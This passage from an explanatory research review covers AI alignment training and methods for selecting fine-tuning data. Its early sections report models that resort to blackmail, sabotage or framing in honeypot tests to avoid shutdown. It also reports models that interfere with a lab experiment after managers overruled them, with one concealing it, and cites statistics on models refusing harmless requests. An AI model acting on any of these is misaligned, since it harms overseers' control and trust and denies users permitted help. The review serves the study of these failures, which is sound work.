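*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with and without reasons more directly. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The company tested for this with honeypots, which are scenarios that give an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Three honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

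Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the training data. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of an agent using tools, so in these scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in stories. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team first tried training the model on examples of good behaviour. They generated scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Next, they added an instruction to the prompt when generating responses, then removed it before training. The best version of the instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant behaved acceptably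 in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often in the second.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

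Training on ten thousand examples of the right choice removed only a third of the misaligned actions, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasoning to the examples removed most of the misaligned actions. Some of the datasets differed in size, but the gap remained when the team repeated several measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each.

This is good evidence that the content of a response matters beyond the action it shows, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons made the difference. The extra instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans, so the second set of responses may have shown a different attitude as well as more explanation. A cleaner test would compare the same responses with and without the stated reasons.

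### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because 3 million tokens of "difficult advice" conversations, about four times the size of LIMA's training set, worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. In the advice conversations, the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant only gives advice, and has no tools and no stake in the outcome.

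In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes, but an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold and explains that the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It then suggests letting the system take easily reversible actions immediately, while people approve the riskier ones.

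Anthropic built the dataset in six steps, using Claude Sonnet 4 throughout:

1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate a scenario for each section in which a user needs help with a difficult, fairly high-stakes problem.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review the prompt and rewrite it, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
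6. Show the whole conversation to Claude along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. The first-draft responses already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so advice of the right general kind wasn't enough. But rewriting can change a response's conclusions, tone and level of detail as well as its reasons, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

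The reasons in all this data are explanations addressed to the user, because the team had turned off Claude's separate reasoning trace. These explanations still seem to have affected how the model reasoned in the honeypots. Models that chose blackmail often called it a grey area and then put their assigned goal first. After training on difficult advice, a model in the same scenario considered blackmail and four other options, and concluded that the company was entitled to replace it.

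Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar recipe for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice-style conversations improved the model on all four alignment tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The tests included an agent facing replacement and a therapist whose patient has delusions, both far from the training data. This suggests the recipe works outside Anthropic, though Google DeepMind didn't test whether it depends on giving reasons.

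The team also learned that too many examples of one behavior can teach a bad habit, even when each example is sensible. They had tried to show appropriate initiative with examples in which the model asked for clarification, and the trained model then asked for clarification about "What is 1+1?"

### Why training near the test hides failures

A developer can usually lower a model's misbehavior rate on a test by training it on examples that resemble the test, but the rate then no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the honeypots.

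The experimental models showed the same problem. Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which uses another model to look for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on difficult advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, ahead of those trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypots. A test kept out of training can reveal a general weakness, but it loses that value once a model is trained on similar examples. Kutasov and colleagues still think such training is sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific trick for getting around a model's safety rules.

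### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Reasons can also appear in training documents other than demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its choices. None of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the document collection approached 350 million tokens, so a small dataset was not enough here.

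Li and colleagues measured what such documents add to demonstrations. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should doubt its own arguments that the end justifies the means. They midtrained models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies without midtraining, including some on responses with reasoning traces, as in the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. In the tests, each model manages a company's email and discovers there that the company may replace it.

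| Misaligned actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues closely reproduced most of these figures when they tested the released models. For Qwen3-32B with midtraining, however, they measured 11% instead of 7%, compared with 14% without midtraining. The benefit is therefore very large for one model and may be quite small for the other. They reused the original midtrained weights and demonstrations, so they checked the later training and the tests but not the documents.

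Li and colleagues measured how much data midtraining saves by varying the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning traces and 10 times fewer with them. A sixtyfold reduction means that about 1,300 demonstrations with midtraining match 80,000 without it. These figures exclude the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents, so the method does not necessarily reduce the total amount of data.

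The advantage of midtraining can also disappear. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning traces, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misaligned actions without midtraining. Either these demonstrations eventually teach what midtraining does, or the test was too easy to show a remaining difference.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

A longer spec might help because it explains its rules or just because it covers more cases. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower subrules. The second and third were the same length, and the training data contained the same number of tokens for all three.

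Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules in the spec reduced misaligned actions. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The rates for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%. Plausibly, a model that has learned a rule's purpose is less likely to reinterpret it this way. But subrules also worked, so the comparison doesn't support replacing detailed rules with general values.

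### When the demonstrations disagree

Baines and colleagues tested how well midtraining works when the training data contains mistakes and mixed messages, as real training sets do. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter that, for example, favours crews with fewer recent voyages. Others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

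When the two approaches conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. In ordinary conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

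They also tested whether midtraining could make up for rules missing from the demonstrations. The midtraining documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the demonstrations covered only five. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised Gemma-3-27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. With a fictional programming language, GLM-4.5-Air's use of undemonstrated rules fell from about 75% to 50% during fine-tuning.

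These tests concern arbitrary rules more than moral reasons. The documents explain that a clerk's purpose is to apply the charter exactly, but offer little argument for why the charter is right. The researchers also ran most conditions only once. In Li and colleagues' more realistic setting, midtraining gave some protection. When 2% of Qwen2.5-32B's demonstrations contradicted the spec, Baines and colleagues measured 31% misaligned actions with midtraining and 65% without, compared with 6% when there were no contradictory examples. More generally, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) confirmed in several settings that later fine-tuning can undo alignment training.

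Later reinforcement learning might also erase the effect. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to train several versions of a small Claude model, the versions first trained on constitution documents and careful demonstrations stayed ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harsher test. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing AIs that choose the aligned action and their reasons for choosing it, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but its average score on realistic agent tasks was no different from that of a model trained without them. It did blackmail less than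 a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, because the documents were not about a spec and no demonstrations of aligned behaviour followed. Li and colleagues also found that midtraining alone fell far short of midtraining followed by demonstrations.

### Small safety sets and needless refusals

Most safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, a narrower goal than preventing blackmail. Small datasets have done well at this. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 reason about 41,000 harmful requests using a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, sound reasoning and use of the relevant rules. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the team reduced these to a varied set of 1,000.

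Fine-tuning a Llama-based reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on this set raised its average safety score from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its average on reasoning tests fell from 56.3% to 55.2%. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares sets of 100 to 2,000 examples and also finds that about 1,000 are enough. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made models about as safe as a full set of 40,000 did.

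A model can score well on such tests by refusing too much. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained without harmless requests complied with only 1.3–2.0% of attacks, but refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding ordinary examples gave a better balance. A small safety set therefore needs examples of when to help as well as when to refuse.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether reasons help with this problem. They mixed 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary ones from Alpaca and varied only the safety responses, which contained a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. They then gave the models harmful requests from two test sets, along with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied.

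| Safety responses in training | Harmful requests, two test sets | Harmless requests, two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Refusal, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, worded generally | 3%, 2% | 66%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Adding a reason after a stock refusal didn't help. The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Kim and Kim concluded that models learn from the fixed opening to react to alarming words. Moving the refusal to the end of the response also reduced false refusals, which fits this explanation. Reasons helped most when they named the particular act, though the model then complied with slightly more harmful requests.

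This is the best controlled of these comparisons because the requests and most of the wording stayed the same. It also shows that the form of a grounded demonstration matters. LIMA's 13 safety examples also included explanations, but there was no matching set without them, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

### After the scores reach zero

The blackmail tests have become too easy to distinguish between methods. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models from three companies took no harmful action in the published blackmail and espionage scenarios, though there were only a few runs of each. The scenarios have been public long enough for developers to train against them, so a score of zero from a newer model is less informative. Such training doesn't explain the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, since the models in those experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic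 published the scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new failures. In one scenario, an AI agent works in a laboratory that plans to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected, and its managers have overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's honeypots after training with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

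Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario partly by searching for failures in Opus 4.5, so the rates don't indicate how often this behavior would occur in normal use. The two Claude models were open about what they did, but they still acted on their own ethical judgment after the people in charge had made a decision. The blackmail tests weren't designed to catch that failure.

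## How are good demonstrations picked from a large pool?

Many of the small datasets described so far began as large ones. The s1 team, for example, cut 59,000 questions to 1,000. LIMA's developers did part of the selection by hand, but nobody can read millions of demonstrations, so researchers have developed automatic methods.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, define the task formally. Let *X* be a pool of *n* demonstrations, and let *m* be the number a developer can afford to train on. For any subset *S*, let Q(*S*) be the quality of the model after training on *S*, as measured by a win rate or a benchmark. Data selection then aims for

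*S*\* = the subset *S* of *X* with *m* members for which Q(*S*) is highest

Nobody can find the best set directly, because the number of ways to choose 6,000 demonstrations from 300,000 has more than 12,000 digits, and finding Q for one set takes a full training run. Selection methods therefore replace Q with something that takes less compute, usually a score for each demonstration. Scoring demonstrations individually treats the value of a set as the sum of its members' values, which is wrong when two good demonstrations are nearly identical.

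The invented pool below shows how much the choice of score matters. A developer wants to keep three of the six demonstrations. The losses are averages per token.

| | Request | Response | Tokens | Grade (0–5) | Loss given the request | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capital of Tanzania | Correct | 5 | 5 | 1.17 | 2.60 |
| B | Fix a misspelt sentence | Correct | 12 | 5 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
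| C | Name for a café | Acceptable | 4 | 4 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| D | Why the sky is blue | Correct | 90 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| E | How vaccines work | Contains an error | 180 | 3 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| F | Story about a lighthouse | Decent | 260 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

### Grading by a stronger model

The most obvious method is to ask a strong model which demonstrations are good. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations from 0 to 5, and then explain the score. They kept the 9,229 demonstrations that scored at least 4.5. In the toy pool, the same rule keeps A, B and D.

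Three people compared a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the 9,229 selected demonstrations with one trained on all of Alpaca. They preferred the model trained on the smaller set on 63 of 160 prompts and the other model on 33, and the rest were ties. The model trained on the smaller set scored slightly lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU (46.1% against 47.9%). Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes on the smaller set, compared with 80 minutes on all of Alpaca.

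ChatGPT graded coarsely, in half-point steps. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 would have let in about 39,000 demonstrations, but some 30,000 of them scored exactly 4.0, and the method can't rank demonstrations with the same score. It also judges each demonstration alone, so it doesn't control the mix of tasks. The filter kept only 85 of Alpaca's 718 coding examples, removing 88% of them compared with 82% of the whole dataset, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's lack of improvement at coding.

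The method relies on the grader recognising wrong answers, which is least likely when the answer is fluent and the subject is difficult. The grades also don't reflect what the student model already knows, so Demonstration A earns full marks even though a model that knows Tanzania's capital has little to learn from it. A low grade doesn't always mean that the author was careless. When the team graded 15,000 demonstrations written by employees of the software company Databricks, only 2,996 passed, about the same share as in Alpaca.

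### Difficulty for the model itself

A developer can instead look for demonstrations that are hard for the student. Loss alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since a response can have a high loss just because its text is unusual. Liu and colleagues selected the demonstrations with the highest perplexity, a measure derived from loss. Most of the responses were very short, and the resulting model was bad.

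Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, correct for this by comparing two losses. Their score, instruction-following difficulty, is

IFD = loss of the answer given the instruction ÷ loss of the answer alone

The response in demonstration A, "It is Dodoma.", had a total loss of 5.85 over five tokens before fine-tuning, or 1.17 per token. If the same response has a loss of 2.60 per token without the question, its IFD is 1.17 ÷ 2.60 = 0.45, so the question more than halves the loss. The IFD is only 0.10 for the spelling correction, because the request contains nearly the whole answer, and 0.90 for the café name, because the request does little to narrow down the possible names.

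The full procedure has three steps:

1. Group the instructions into 100 clusters of similar ones, take ten from each, and train the student on these 1,000 demonstrations for one pass, so that it has some experience of following instructions.
2. Use this model to calculate the IFD of every demonstration in the pool.
3. Discard any score above 1, then keep the highest of the rest.

A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict, as might happen if the instruction were a question about noble gases and the response were a soup recipe. In the toy pool, the method keeps C, E and F, the half that the grader rejected.

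LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 5% of Alpaca chosen this way won 49 of 100 comparisons with the original Alpaca model and lost 26, according to three human judges. Its MMLU score fell from 41.7% to 36.5%, a larger drop than AlpaGasus had. The most common requests in the top-scoring 5% were for stories, lists and explanations, while the bottom 5% consisted largely of requests to edit or classify sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Thousands of different stories would satisfy the same request, so knowing the request doesn't make any one of them very predictable.

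Mistakes can also raise the IFD score. An answer that contradicts what the model knows is harder to predict from the question, so a wrong answer may be mistaken for a difficult one. IFD should work best on a pool whose responses are already sound. The results in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* fit this. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 demonstrations chosen by IFD scored 5.91 out of 10 on MT-Bench when the pool was of high quality, but only 2.46 when it was a poorer mixture that included Alpaca.

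### Scoring with a much smaller model

Calculating IFD requires running the student over the whole pool twice, which took 161 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cut this to 8 minutes by replacing the student with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. By the paper's figures, grading with ChatGPT takes 120 minutes. That is longer than the 66 minutes of training AlpaGasus saved on its smaller model, so grading saves time only if the student is larger or the developer reuses the result.

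The method assumes that the same instructions are difficult for small and large models. Across three datasets, GPT-2's and LLaMA-2-7B's rankings of demonstrations by IFD score had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. Agreement was much weaker at the top of the list, which is the only part that matters for selection. Of the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 ranked highest, 28% were also in LLaMA's top 5%.

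GPT-4 still judged the models trained on either subset to be better than the one trained on all of Alpaca. Wins exceeded losses by 13% of the prompts for the subset GPT-2 chose, and by 30% for the subset chosen by LLaMA, the student itself. Selecting by the student's own scores evidently works better, but since two subsets with little in common both beat the full dataset, there is probably no single best subset.

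*Superfiltering* also changes the formula without changing its name. It divides perplexities instead of losses, as does *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the new score depends on the difference between the two losses, whereas the old one depends on their ratio:

IFD (perplexity version) = exp(loss given the instruction − loss alone)

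The threshold of 1 has the same meaning in both formulas, but the rankings can differ. The original formula ranks demonstration E (1.40 ÷ 2.00 = 0.70) above D (0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.60). The new one ranks D (exp(−0.40) = 0.67) above E (exp(−0.60) = 0.55), and the method keeps C, D and F.

### Complexity, quality and diversity

Liu and colleagues combined several criteria in a method called DEITA. ChatGPT tends to give most demonstrations similar scores when it sees them one at a time, as AlpaGasus's tied grades suggest. DEITA gets finer distinctions by having it compare versions of the same demonstration:

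1. Take 2,000 demonstrations from Alpaca and have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions together and have it rank and score them.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict these complexity scores.
4. Do the same with increasingly helpful and detailed versions of each response, to train a second model that predicts quality.
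5. Score every demonstration in the pool with both models, multiply the two scores, and sort the pool by the result.
6. Go down the list and add each demonstration unless it is too similar to one already chosen. Stop at *m*.

The last step is a greedy filter, which goes through the demonstrations from the highest score down and never reverses a choice. It represents each demonstration as an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that roughly captures what the text is about, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Suppose the top three demonstrations score 20, 18 and 15, and the first two have a similarity of 0.95. With a limit of 0.9, the filter keeps the first, skips the second, and keeps the third if its similarity to the first is below the limit.

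Implementing the filter exactly as the paper describes it would favour near-duplicates, because it adds a demonstration when its distance from the nearest chosen one is below 0.9. The number makes sense as a similarity. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule more sensibly, as requiring a minimum distance.

DEITA selected 6,000 demonstrations from a pool of 300,000, and LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, fine-tuned from the same base model on 125,000 demonstrations, scored 6.39. Using 3,000 selected demonstrations worked about as well as using the whole pool. As the team selected more, the model's scores rose and then declined, which they took as evidence that even a good pool contains a limited amount of useful data. This is plausible because each added demonstration is rated lower than the ones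 before it.

DEITA is cheaper than having ChatGPT grade the entire pool, though it still has to run two scoring models and an embedding model over everything. Both scorers were trained to imitate ChatGPT's ratings of 2,000 Alpaca examples, and what they learned may not carry over to other data, such as long technical conversations. DEITA also adds up the complexity scores of a conversation's turns, so a conversation can rank highly just by being long.

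### Gradients that point towards a task

Unlike these methods, which select data without regard to the model's intended use, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few examples of a target task and searches for training data that would improve the model on that task.

Their method uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a demonstration is a list with one entry for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. In the simplest form of training, a step on demonstration *z* changes the weights by −η times the gradient g(*z*), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on the loss of a target example *z*′ is approximately

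change in loss on *z*′ ≈ −η × (g(*z*) · g(*z*′))

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, a model might have only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, and a target example with gradient (2, 2). A demonstration with gradient (3, 1) has an inner product of 3×2 + 1×2 = 8 with the target, so training on it should lower the target loss by about 0.08. One with gradient (−1, 0) has an inner product of −2 and should raise the loss by 0.02. Adding up these effects over the passes of a training run gives an estimate of each demonstration's influence on the target.

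Xia and colleagues had to make three changes before this worked for language models. Developers normally train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using past gradients, so LESS uses Adam's step in place of g(*z*). Short responses also tend to have larger gradients, because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and the token gradients cancel out more in a long response. The plain inner product therefore picked too many short responses, and LESS instead uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. Finally, the gradients depend on the model's weights during training, which depend on data that LESS has yet to choose, so the team first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and takes the gradients from that run.

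A gradient with 7 billion entries is too large to store for every demonstration. LESS trains only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, which reduces each gradient to less than 2% of that size. It then uses random projection to shrink each gradient to 8,192 numbers. To compute each number, LESS randomly flips the signs of some of the gradient's entries and adds all the entries up, using the same flips for every demonstration.

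The two-weight example shows why the result is useful. With the signs (+, +), the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2) become 4 and 4, whose product is 16. With (+, −), they become 2 and 0, whose product is 0. The other two sign patterns give the same two products, so the average is 8, the true inner product. Any one random pattern gives a poor estimate, but an average over 8,192 of them is usually close.

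If the target has several parts, such as different languages, LESS scores each demonstration by its greatest influence on any one part and keeps the highest-scoring 5%. It needs very few target examples. For a test of question answering in nine languages, it used one per language.

Even with these savings, LESS needs a lot of computation. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give formulas for the computation each method needs. By these formulas, choosing 10,000 demonstrations from 200,000 with LESS takes about 30 times as much computation as training on the 10,000. Choosing them from 5.8 million takes about 870 times as much, which was more than they could run. LESS also chooses demonstrations to lower the loss on a few reference answers, and, as with InstructGPT and LIMA, a lower loss does not reliably mean a better assistant.

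### Similar representations

Ivison and colleagues' RDS+ also starts from target examples but needs no gradients. It compares the model's internal representations of texts, on the assumption that demonstrations the model represents similarly will teach it similar things.

RDS+ runs each demonstration through the model once, and the last layer produces a list of numbers at every token. RDS+ averages these lists with weights that increase steadily along the text, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a text of four tokens. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so only its later representations can reflect the whole text. The method then calculates the cosine similarity between every demonstration and every target example. It cycles through the target examples, picking for each the most similar demonstration not yet picked for that example, until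 it has *m* demonstrations.

When the team selected demonstrations for several tasks at once, taking turns among the tasks worked better than averaging the similarities. Grade-school mathematics had consistently higher similarity scores than open-ended chat, so it would have dominated the selection under averaging. The mean score on the team's seven tests was 50.9 with taking turns and 47.9 with averaging.

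The team also tried leaving out parts of the demonstrations. In this experiment, RDS+ scored 46.4 with the full text, 45.1 with only the responses and 43.2 with only the prompts. It is odd that responses did better than prompts, since the response to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. These are single training runs, so differences of about a point may be chance.

Scoring 5.8 million demonstrations to choose 10,000 takes about 190 times as much computation as training on the chosen ones, but a different model can do the scoring. When Qwen2.5-1.5B selected data for itself and seven other models of up to 70 billion parameters, the eight models' average score was about one point lower than with the best selector. A developer could therefore use a small model to choose data for a large one, as in Superfiltering.

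Similarity doesn't show whether a response is correct. An answer that wrongly names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital probably looks much like one that correctly names Dodoma. RDS+ also depends entirely on the target examples, so it won't select for any ability they leave out.

### The thousand longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried keeping the 1,000 demonstrations with the longest responses, a rule that needs no model. From the toy pool, this rule selects D, E and F. None of the six demonstrations is selected by all three methods (grading, the original IFD and length).

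The rule worked very well. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of a Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest demonstrations to those of the same model trained on other data. In the AlpaGasus row, the other data is the 1,000 demonstrations with the highest grades. The last column gives the average length of the other model's responses to the test prompts. The model trained on the longest demonstrations averaged 225 tokens.

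| Rival's training data | Longest preferred | Tie | Rival preferred | Rival's response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 from Alpaca | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 86 tokens |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 100 tokens |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 212 tokens |

The judge's bias toward long answers could explain much of the rule's advantage in the first two rows, where the winning model's responses were more than twice as long. It can't explain the win over LIMA, whose model wrote responses of nearly the same length. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results with a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, and report that the model still followed instructions well when they forced it to write shorter or longer answers. The advantage over LIMA did not hold for every base model. With Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses on 44.3% of prompts and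 the other model's on 36.2%.

Zhao and colleagues think long responses contain more to learn from and are harder to memorise. Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses average 257 tokens, against 51 for the whole dataset, so they contain as much text as about 5,000 average responses. Because two sets of 1,000 demonstrations can differ this much in size, a method that happens to favour long responses has an advantage whenever methods are compared using the same number of examples.

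Response length can also identify useful demonstrations that accuracy grades would exclude. ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest responses a grade of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, selecting by length worked almost as well as DEITA's trained quality scorer on the poorer pool (5.65 against 5.67 on MT-Bench), but less well on the better one (5.94 against 6.19). All these scores come from judge models that assess open-ended answers. They are good evidence that detailed responses are useful demonstrations of how an assistant should write, but they don't show that errors in those responses can be safely ignored.

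### Choosing for a particular student

More recent methods tailor the selection more closely to the student, the model that will train on the data. *The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) examines one such method, GRAPE, which compares several correct solutions to the same problem and picks the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. That solution is the closest to the student's own way of writing. GRAPE doesn't contradict IFD, though it may seem to, because IFD chooses between requests rather than between answers to the same request.

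GRAPE's rule worked when all the solutions came from one teacher. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.2% after training on the third of QwQ-32B's solutions to which it assigned the highest probability, compared with 32.0% after training on the least probable third. The rule failed with long reasoning traces from three different teachers. The student assigned the highest probability to Qwen3-32B's traces but learned least from them.

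Just and colleagues suggest that students learn individual steps and recombine them, so the probability of a whole trace is the wrong thing to measure. In their data, a step in a new solution had a close match in the training set (an average similarity of 0.94), while a whole solution did not (0.76). This is only suggestive, because short passages of mathematics may resemble each other anyway. Their own method, LALP, breaks each trace into steps and scores every step using only the problem and a few steps before it:

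LALP = the average over all steps of (the average log probability of the step's tokens, given the problem and the last few steps)

LALP counts each step equally, so a long-winded passage can't dominate the score. Long texts also tend to become more predictable as they go on, but this doesn't raise a trace's score. When choosing one trace per problem from the mixed pool, LALP raised accuracy in mathematics by up to 9.4 percentage points compared with GRAPE's rule. LALP needs a separate pass of the model for every step, plus a large model to divide the traces into steps.

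Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, select demonstrations by testing how the student model responds to training. They update the model once on a small batch, record how much the loss on each demonstration falls, and restore the original weights. After repeating this on many batches, they train a small network to predict which of two demonstrations produces the larger fall. The network scores the rest of the pool, and a greedy procedure selects demonstrations by the sum of this score, a quality grade and a bonus for being unlike those already chosen.

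Training on the 5% of a dataset of instructions about images that the method selected gave 100.8% of the performance of training on all of it, and training on 15% gave 102.7%. The method worked better when the team probed the original model than when they probed one already trained on 5% of the data. But LESS and IFD both benefited from such a warm-up, so the best time to measure a student seems to depend on the method. A quickly falling loss may only mean that a demonstration is easy to imitate, which is presumably why the quality and diversity terms help.

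### Letting an agent choose

Since the methods favour such different data, a developer still has to decide which suits the job. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, hand this decision to a system called DataMaster. The developer writes a request in plain language, such as "Select mathematical reasoning data", and four AI agents work through the pool in turn:

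1. The first groups the pool by subject and keeps the relevant groups.
2. The second inspects samples and writes filtering rules, for example on length or forbidden keywords.
3. The third decides how much weight to give each of four measures of what the student could learn, including its loss, and keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations.
4. The fourth writes a marking scheme suited to the request and grades what is left.

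For medical questions, the third agent might favour high-loss demonstrations, which could contain facts the student lacks. For mathematics, it gives loss less weight. The agents' language model cost under $5 per selection on average, not counting the computation needed to measure the student.

DataMaster selected 10,000 demonstrations at a time. Models trained on its selections beat those trained on the fixed methods' selections in 16 of 18 tests on mathematics, medicine and code, and beat those trained on the whole pool in 12. The margins were often small, and across the six mathematics tests its models averaged 32.9%, compared with 32.0% for the full pools. Models trained on selections by Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent included for comparison, averaged 31.5% and beat DataMaster's in some tests, so much of the benefit may come from having any capable agent look at the data.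 DataMaster also never trains a model to check its choices, so if its selections don't suit the student model, the developer finds out only after fine-tuning.

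## Do selection methods beat choosing at random?

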